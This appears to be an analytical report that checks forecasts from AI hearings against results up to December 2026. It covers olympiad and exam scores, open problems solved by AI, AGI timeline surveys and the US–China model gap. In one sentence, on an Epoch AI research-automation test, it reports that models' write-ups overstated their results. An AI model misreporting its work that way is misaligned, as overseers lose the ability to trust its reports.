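In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. They worked in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had reached silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

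Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, with very hard questions collected from specialists. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

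The rise is real, but smaller than those figures suggest. Phan and colleagues tested each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The 2026 score also comes from a model with tools, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was tested without them. Independent testing still supports the upward trend. The exam's makers later issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it.

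A system with high scores can also have odd weaknesses. Russell told senators that Go programs rated far above the best human player had lost to an average player who used an unusual style. An exam cannot reveal such a weakness unless somebody thinks to test for it.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Unsolved research problems meet Marcus's standard better than any exam, because nobody has published the answers. They are also much closer to what Amodei forecast than exams are.

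*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The analysis found no sign that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, which takes less insight than finding a proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

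Those six months overlap with Amodei's window by only about seven weeks, and the best-known results came later:

| Result | Date | Inside Amodei's window? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Yes |
| 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | November 2025 | Yes |
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem | 8 September 2026 | No |
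| 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 9 November 2026 | No |
| Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | 24 November 2026 | No |
| Strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | 24 November 2026 | No |

The first of the major 2026 results in the table came about six weeks after the deadline. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

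The matrix result is an example of an insight that specialists did not expect. Many researchers expected someone to eventually find a way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices in only slightly more than n² steps. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps.

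The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the Navier–Stokes result, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. Although the dispute matters for who deserves the prize, it hardly affects Amodei's forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof for the case without an outside force, which Terence Tao described on his blog in November, also relied heavily on AI.

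There is less evidence outside mathematics and computer science. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system did. That month Insilico Medicine gave a drug found with AI to the first patient in a late-stage trial, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years.

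### Guessing and open-ended research

The sceptics' complaint about unreliability has held up better than their complaint about reasoning. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. If a model gives $W$ wrong answers and declines to answer $D$ questions, its "hallucination rate" is

$$H = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. The one with a rate of 59 per cent gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer about 16 times, while the one with a rate of 4 per cent gives about two wrong answers and declines about 38 times.

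Those are real rates from autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In October, it reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Two of the most capable models available therefore still guess at least half the time when they don't know the answer, even at their longest thinking settings.

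The spread between models is also evidence against Marcus's word "inherent". If guessing were built into the technology, no developer should be able to get the rate down to 4 per cent. The rate seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty. Declining to guess is only one part of reliability, though, and agents' low success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks suggest that other parts are harder to fix.

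Sam Altman told the same hearing that models were getting more accurate, and that he worried people would check them less as they improved. His worry applies well to a model that is usually right but sometimes guesses wrong, because users get little warning that an answer is a guess.

Open-ended research is the other weak area. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, which is the problem Marcus had described.

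In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with the successes in mathematics. Models do best where software can check the answer, as on METR's tasks, but a proof checker can't assess whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Two small studies can't show how general the weakness is, but it resembles what Russell meant when he listed cumulative discovery among the missing pieces.

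### Whether newer systems still count as language models

A sceptic can argue that nothing since 2023 has refuted the testimony, because the witnesses were talking about language models alone. Newer systems add tools, search and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts).

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator scores them and keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Without the evaluator, the language model would have had trouble identifying which of its ideas worked.

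The reply is much weaker for reasoning itself. Russell had argued that language models could not deliberate because they have a fixed number of layers and no memory. Developers got around both limits by training models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The text serves as a memory, and the model runs through its layers again for each additional word. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to do this, and o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the exam where GPT-4o had solved 12 per cent. Neither o1 nor OpenAI's olympiad model used tools.

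Reinforcement learning changed how developers trained these models, but the models still produce text one word at a time. This fits poorly with LeCun's expectation that reasoning would come from systems that work differently. It fits better with the position of Russell, who cited Google's plan to combine reinforcement learning with language models as a reason not to be complacent. He claimed only that more data and computing power would not be enough by themselves, and nobody has tested that because developers kept adding other things.

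The reply also makes scepticism about language models less relevant to the senators' question, which was what AI would be able to do. Most of them had no reason to care which training method it used. If every improvement disqualifies a system from counting as a language model, no improvement can refute the scepticism, but the scepticism no longer implies much about AI.

### Verdicts by claim

| Claim | Window closes | Verdict |
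|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much better at science and engineering (Amodei) | July 2026 | Held |
| AI contributes to extraordinary insights across many disciplines (Amodei) | July 2026 | Failed |
| AI greatly accelerates treatments for diseases such as cancer (Amodei) | Unclear ("next few years") | Not scoreable |
| AI makes progress on reasoning (LeCun) | September 2033 | Held |
| AI can plan in the physical world, for example as a household robot (LeCun) | September 2033 | Open |
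| Systems very different from language models take over (LeCun) | September 2033 | Open |
| The AI of 2023 comes to look weak at planning and reasoning (Marcus) | May 2043 | Held |
| More data and computing power alone do not produce AGI (Russell) | None | Not scoreable |
| Productivity gains take decades to appear (Ding) | None ("decades") | Open |
| AI is very far from a "Terminator" (Chowdhury) | None | Not scoreable |

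The verdict on Amodei's main forecast is the most debatable. He was very nearly right about mathematics. A scorer who counts AlphaEvolve, or any of the problems resolved in June and July 2026, could reasonably say that the insights in that field arrived on time. The forecast fails mainly on breadth, because even in December 2026 the major results are concentrated in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, a much narrower range than "broad swaths of many" disciplines. Amodei could reply that he only wrote "may", but then no outcome could have proved him wrong.

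Ding's forecast looks good so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Three years is too short to confirm a claim about decades, though a sudden jump in productivity could refute it.

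## Timelines to AGI: surveys and forecasting contests

Witnesses told legislators that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be less than two years away, or perhaps fifty, or that they had no idea when it would come. Nearly all of these forecasts are still unresolved. But AI researchers and contest forecasters answered similar questions over the same years, and the outcomes of some of those questions are now known.

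### Ten statements about when AGI will arrive

The British entries in the table below come from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) and from an uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Among the American witnesses, Helen Toner drew on her time on OpenAI's board (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024), and Jack Clark wrote as a co-founder of Anthropic (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, defined AGI in his written testimony and called its exact arrival difficult to predict (*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2025). He gave dates only in his spoken remarks, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed.

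| Witness | Testimony | Timeline | Definition | Hedge | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Osborne (Oxford) | January 2023, UK | "even this century" | At least as capable as human beings | "might" | 2100 |
| Michael Cohen (Oxford) | January 2023, UK | None | Better than people at pretty much any task | "no idea" when | None |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | May 2023 | "may take a long time" | None | "I'm not sure" | None |
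| Gary Marcus (New York University) | May 2023 | 50 years | None, but it replaces many human jobs | "maybe let's say" | May 2073 |
| Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) | July 2023 | A few years to a couple of decades | Matches or beats people on most cognitive tasks | "plausible" | July 2043 |
| William Saunders (formerly OpenAI) | September 2024 | "as little as three years" | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | "plausible" | None |
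| Helen Toner (formerly OpenAI's board) | September 2024 | 10 or 20 years; for some insiders, 1–3 | Roughly as smart as a human | "real possibility" | September 2044 |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google) | April 2025 | 3 to 4 years | Human-level cognitive abilities | "some people think" | April 2029 |
| Jack Clark (Anthropic) | June 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "could be buildable" | Early 2027 |
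| Roman Yampolskiy (Louisville) | December 2025, UK | 2027 to 2030 | Does any useful work expected of an online employee | "depending on the definitions" | End of 2030 |

Toner and Schmidt mostly reported what other people believed. Toner described the expectations of scientists and engineers at the leading companies, and wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare. Schmidt attributed the estimate of three to four years to "some people", though he spoke for the industry when he said that superintelligence, meaning AI above human level, could come within a decade. If insiders did hold these views, both witnesses' reports were accurate no matter when AGI arrives.

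Senator Blumenthal was less careful at the 2024 hearing. In remarks quoted by TIME, he first mentioned a timeline of 10 or 20 years, then said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Toner had given one to three years as the short end of the range and attributed it to some insiders.

Company leaders made bolder forecasts outside their testimony. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* quotes Dario Amodei as expecting AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything "most likely" in 2026 or 2027, and Altman as saying that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. Neither man made his forecast in his own testimony, so this report gives them no verdict, although they are much easier to score than most forecasts in the table.

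### Why so few of them can fail

Saunders called three years "plausible", which does not exclude any other date, and he also told senators that there were "significant gaps to close". If three years counts as his deadline anyway, his forecast can't be marked wrong before 17 September 2027. Clark's "buildable" is looser still, because a company might be able to build a system but choose not to.

Bengio's range would fit an arrival in 2027 or in 2042, and a government would prepare very differently for the two. He also changed the range within five months. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for the closed Senate forum that December, he gave "a few years to a few decades" and added autonomy to the definition. He may have become less sure or been describing a harder target.

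Marcus's figure, which sounds the most casual of all, is the easiest to refute soon, because if AGI arrived in 2030, he would be wrong by more than four decades.

Yampolskiy was the only one of the ten to give a probability for his forecast. When a peer asked how certain he was, he answered that "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe is reasonable". He had already described human-level AI, the superintelligence he expected soon after, and unprecedented unemployment, so "that" could refer to any or all of these. He immediately distinguished having a capability from deploying it, which suggests that he meant only human-level AI. On that reading, his Brier score will be 0.01 if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if it does not.

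The forecasts by Bengio, Marcus, Clark and Yampolskiy are therefore rated open, as is Saunders's if it is read as a three-year forecast. Osborne, Cohen and Altman made no claims that an outcome could contradict, and neither did Toner or Schmidt when they reported what others believed.

Schmidt made one short-term forecast of his own. He told the House committee that "in the next year" the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students. That year ended in April 2026, after the olympiad gold medals of July 2025 but before the wave of solved research problems in the second half of 2026. He named no test for the forecast, so it is unclear whether he was right or a few months early.

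### One set of systems, two definitions

OpenAI alone has supplied two definitions of AGI that lead to opposite conclusions about whether the AI of December 2026 qualifies. Saunders used the one from its mission statement, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

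Today's models comfortably meet Altman's version. They outscore virologists on written tests, finish software tasks that take a professional days, and have solved research problems that mathematicians could not.

Current systems don't meet the definition of AGI that Saunders used. OpenAI's own agents finished fewer than half of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and none of the six models Hong tested on real jobs reached the standard expected of an employee. Much valuable work is also physical. So a scorer using Altman's definition would mark Saunders's forecast as correct, nine months before the three years are up, while one using Saunders's own definition would leave it open.

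One paragraph of Clark's testimony has the same ambiguity. He first defined powerful AI as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", and the models of late 2026 clearly meet that definition when compared with those of June 2025. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a higher standard. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours fit that phrase surprisingly well, but only in mathematics.

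Yampolskiy took his dates from prediction markets, where the exact terms of a question matter just as much. The long-running question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car. An online employee never has to do that, so the Metaculus question could stay open for years after AGI as Yampolskiy described it had arrived.

A graded scale avoids some of this. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), one peer recommended Google DeepMind's five levels, which run from an unskilled human to a system that outperforms everybody. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, and the peer put general AI at level 1. But DeepMind gave that rating in 2023, and it poorly described the systems available when the peer spoke in January 2026.

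Toner called the concept of AGI "highly contested" and thought legislators should not dwell on how to define it. She argued that policy should respond to the money and talent going into machines that can do a growing share of human work. That is good advice for deciding whether to prepare, since the measures she recommended, such as audits and whistleblower protection, are worth having under any definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide afterwards whether a forecast came true.

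### What AI researchers expected

The AI Impacts project runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 and 2022 results below come from *2022 AI expert survey results*, and the 2023 result comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

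| Survey | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed in six years, then moved twelve years earlier in the next year, during which ChatGPT was released. Bengio said his own estimate also moved earlier. Before the recent chatbots, he had thought human-level AI was a few decades to a century away.

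Small changes in wording change these answers a lot. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. It also asks separately about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor", when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but in the 2023 survey the 50 per cent date for full automation was 2116, almost seventy years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Given this sensitivity to wording, a gap of ten or twenty years between a witness's forecast and a survey's is not very meaningful.

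With that allowance, the witnesses of 2023 and 2024 do not look like outliers. Bengio's range ends four years before the researchers' even-odds date, but his forecast covered only most cognitive tasks, while the survey covered every task. Marcus's date was 26 years later than the survey's. Saunders, who called three years plausible, sounds far more extreme than either. But it is reasonable to call a 10 per cent chance plausible, and that is the chance the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for 2027 or earlier, when his three years end.

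Part of the disagreement was about what was still missing. Bengio told senators that Geoffrey Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, believed that some aspects of reasoning still needed new ideas, though Bengio suspected that a breakthrough was close. Models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, fourteen months after he testified. This supports his hunch and makes the short end of his range more likely than it looked at the time.

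### How contest forecasters did

Unlike surveys, forecasting contests reward accuracy. The largest one to cover AI ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts had proved accurate.

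By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored higher than both groups expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

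Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton who testified beside Yampolskiy, cited the least accurate forecasts to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In 2022, superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders had given it 8 per cent. When an AI did win gold, those forecasts earned Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.85, where 1 is the worst possible score, so the insiders' greater knowledge helped them only slightly.

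Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change about as fast as they have in the past. That habit probably hurt their AI forecasts. Anyone who trusted the most accurate forecasters of 2022 would have thought the witnesses of 2023 were alarmist about what AI would soon be able to do, and would have been wrong, at least about mathematics.

People with short timelines did better on a later test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. They were worse at predicting how the world would respond. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress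 in 2026* reports that they underestimated the industry's revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care.

Forecasters who correctly predict one year of AI test scores may still be wrong about 2030, because two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about how high a score has to be before AI can do everybody's job.

### Timelines in 2026

Superforecasters have since changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The public's forecast is much later than in July 2023, when most Americans in a poll cited by TIME expected AGI within five years, but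 the two questions are quite different.

These forecasts may already be too slow. All three groups predicted how long a task AI would manage at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. Their medians fell between 3 and 3.5 hours. The best models of early 2026 could handle tasks about eight times as long at 50 per cent reliability as at 80 per cent. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, which can handle tasks of about 40 hours at 50 per cent reliability, it can handle tasks of about five hours at 80 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the ratio could easily be different for the newest models.

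Forecasts for AGI itself still vary widely. The respondents with short timelines had a median of 2030, the year Yampolskiy's range ends. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and the same chance of arriving after 2195. Such a wide range is probably a more honest statement of what anyone knows than most of the testimony.

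### Company staff, academics and the calendar

At first glance, people from AI companies gave shorter timelines than academics did. Saunders said three years, Clark said less than two, and Schmidt relayed an estimate of three to four. Among the academics, Marcus said fifty years, Osborne spoke of the century, and Cohen would not guess.

Two witnesses do not fit the pattern. Altman ran the most prominent AI company when he said AGI might take a long time, and Yampolskiy is a professor.

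The year of the testimony explains the difference at least as well as the witness's employer does. Every timeline in the table longer than five years comes from 2023, except the 10 or 20 years that Toner reported. The answers without a date also come from 2023. Every company figure under five years comes from 2024 or 2025, after researchers in general had shortened their timelines. The only professor in the table who testified after 2023 gave one of the shortest ranges. Ten witnesses are too few to separate the two explanations, and no committee asked the same person for a date twice.

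Witness selection also affects the forecasts. The 2024 hearing was called "Insiders' Perspectives", so the subcommittee sought witnesses who had worked where staff take AGI seriously, and many of them had presumably chosen to work there because they thought AGI was achievable. Surveys have a milder version of this bias because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, researchers who are optimistic about a field are more likely to be in it. Committees also invite people because they disagree. Marcus was a well-known critic of current AI, and Mollick told the joint committee that he was more sceptical than Yampolskiy about superintelligence.

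The suspicion that company forecasts help sell the product fits Clark, whose testimony asked for faster government adoption of AI, but not Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI and was urging senators to regulate it. His short timeline more likely reflects what people inside the company believed. They could all be wrong, though, because they had read the same results and talked mostly to one another.

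### Evidence before the deadline

Waiting until 2043 to learn anything about Bengio's forecast would be absurd. Events along the way can favour one view over another, provided that the two views gave different odds beforehand. The ratio of those odds measures how strongly the event counts:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{view A})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{view B})}$$

In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. Using the figures at the edge of each group, the first group gave this outcome 2.7 times the probability that the second did (0.81 / 0.30). Someone who had trusted the two groups equally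 should now give the first about 73 per cent of the weight and the second 27 per cent.

That shift is real but not decisive, and it applies to forecasts about mathematics. Schmidt had said AI could improve fastest in mathematics and programming, because a machine can check its own answers there. His proposed marker for the shift to AGI was an AI's ability to produce knowledge from its own findings instead of recombining what people had written. The 2026 proofs arguably meet it, but they come from the fields where he expected this ability first, so they are weaker evidence about nursing or management than meeting the marker would suggest.

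Results on ordinary work are more relevant to Saunders's definition, and they make AGI by September 2027 look less likely. Agents fail more than half of the half-day tasks delegated to them, so they would have to improve very quickly to outperform people at most jobs by then. The length of task they can handle has been growing about that fast, so it would be rash to rule this out. Marcus's estimate of fifty years has also become harder to defend, although only the arrival of AGI could refute it.

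Scorers can choose the criteria for open forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. For Saunders's forecast, they could list the occupations that account for more than half of US wages and require agents to do each one unsupervised, at least as well as an ordinary employee. Clark's forecast needs a criterion sooner, because early 2027 is less than four months away and nobody has agreed on what would count as a "country of geniuses".

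## The US–China gap: comparisons of models

At the hearing of 25 July 2023, Senator Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in developing AI, and whether China was one of them. Stuart Russell put Britain first for basic research. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, where companies had mostly built "copycat systems" that were much worse than those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

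### What witnesses said about China

Russell had been in China the month before he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, talking to the main institutions working on AGI. According to the committee's record, he said China was most effective at recognising voices, faces and the way people walk. He had sat on a panel for the country's top 50 AI start-ups, and he thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. He said the Chinese were "not really that close" in reasoning and planning. He also thought China was ruining a fairly good academic sector by making researchers meet publication targets.

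These remarks get no verdict because they describe mid-2023, and Russell said he meant the threat that China "currently" presented. Blumenthal drew a broader conclusion, joking that it was hard to build a superhuman thinking machine "if you don't allow humans to think", and Russell agreed. Eighteen months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length. That release would count against the exchange if it were read as a forecast about reasoning.

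Other witnesses made different comparisons. Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023 that China's armed forces were devoting a larger share of their budget to AI than the Pentagon was. That September, Jeffrey Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. In May 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman testified that it was hard to say how far ahead the United States was, but he thought the lead was not a huge amount of time.

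Wang was talking about money, Ding about adoption and Altman about models, so all three could be right. None of them gave a date by which China would catch up, and "not a huge amount of time" doesn't specify how long. Their statements can still be checked against the evidence as descriptions, and the best evidence is on models.

### Turning a score into months

To measure a lag in months, an evaluator takes a Chinese model's score and looks for the first US model that scored at least as high. If the Chinese model came out on date $t_C$ and that US model on date $t_U$, the lag is

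$$L = t_C - t_U$$

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 6 November 2025 and scored 145.05. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first US model to pass that score, with 146.76. The Chinese model therefore lagged by 204 days, or 6.7 months.

The estimated lag depends heavily on small differences in the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking's uncertainty interval starts at 142.80, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.67 in Epoch AI's list of leading models. If Kimi had scored just below its interval, its closest match would have been o1 and the lag would have been more than ten months.

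The lag also depends on which Chinese model the evaluator picks. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had already scored 145.26 in July 2025, about three months after o3. A lag calculated from Qwen's release is less than half as long as one calculated from Kimi's, although their scores are practically the same. Between the two releases, the best Chinese score barely changed while US companies moved ahead. The lag always grows until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly.

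Averages over several years are more informative. Epoch AI found that US companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The three-month gap for Qwen falls slightly outside that range, so Epoch's calculation must differ in some detail. These findings support both Russell's description of 2023 and Altman's of 2025, if seven months is not a huge amount of time.

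All these figures use release dates, which show when a company published a model, not when it could first build one. A company that keeps its best model private for three months looks three months slower than it is.

### DeepSeek and the cost of a training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built from V3, on 20 January 2025. The releases attracted attention largely because DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a small fraction of what people assumed US companies were spending.

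DeepSeek got its figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the training run that produced V3. DeepSeek pointed out that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is useful for comparing training runs, but a company starting from nothing could not have reproduced DeepSeek's work for under $6 million.

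A model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily cheap to use. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one of the American models cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

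### What the US government's tests found

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of a model whose lag behind American models differs greatly between two evaluators' tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report in April 2026, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta$ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

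$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts ability to a points scale on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. With a gap of that size, if GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about a 7 per cent chance.

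The gap varied a lot between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating software between languages, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |

The mathematics test was too easy to separate the two models. The last two tests are harder and their tasks are not public, so developers are less able to train on them, deliberately or not. V4 Pro did much worse on those two, which suggests that public tests overstate its ability.

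There is little sign that politics distorted CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, although CAISI is not a neutral party. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the September 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. Its estimate is also close to Epoch's average of seven months.

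### Third in July, ninth in September

Three Chinese models led the open-weight category in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed the best two at 54 points on its index, 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

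Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July and looked like a bigger step. The news site Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth.

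Even in July, third place overstated K3's standing. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

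| Chinese model | Release | Who estimated the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

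Britain's AI Security Institute also found a narrowing gap, though only for cyber skills. It estimated that the best open models of 2026 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

The best open-weight models are still Chinese in December 2026, but estimates of how far they trail American models still vary. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese companies' use of American models for training.

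China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, a record low. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months. V4 Pro, for example, came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but trailed the frontier by eight months overall.

### A month in 2026 and a month in 2023

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the old rate and about 8 at the new one.

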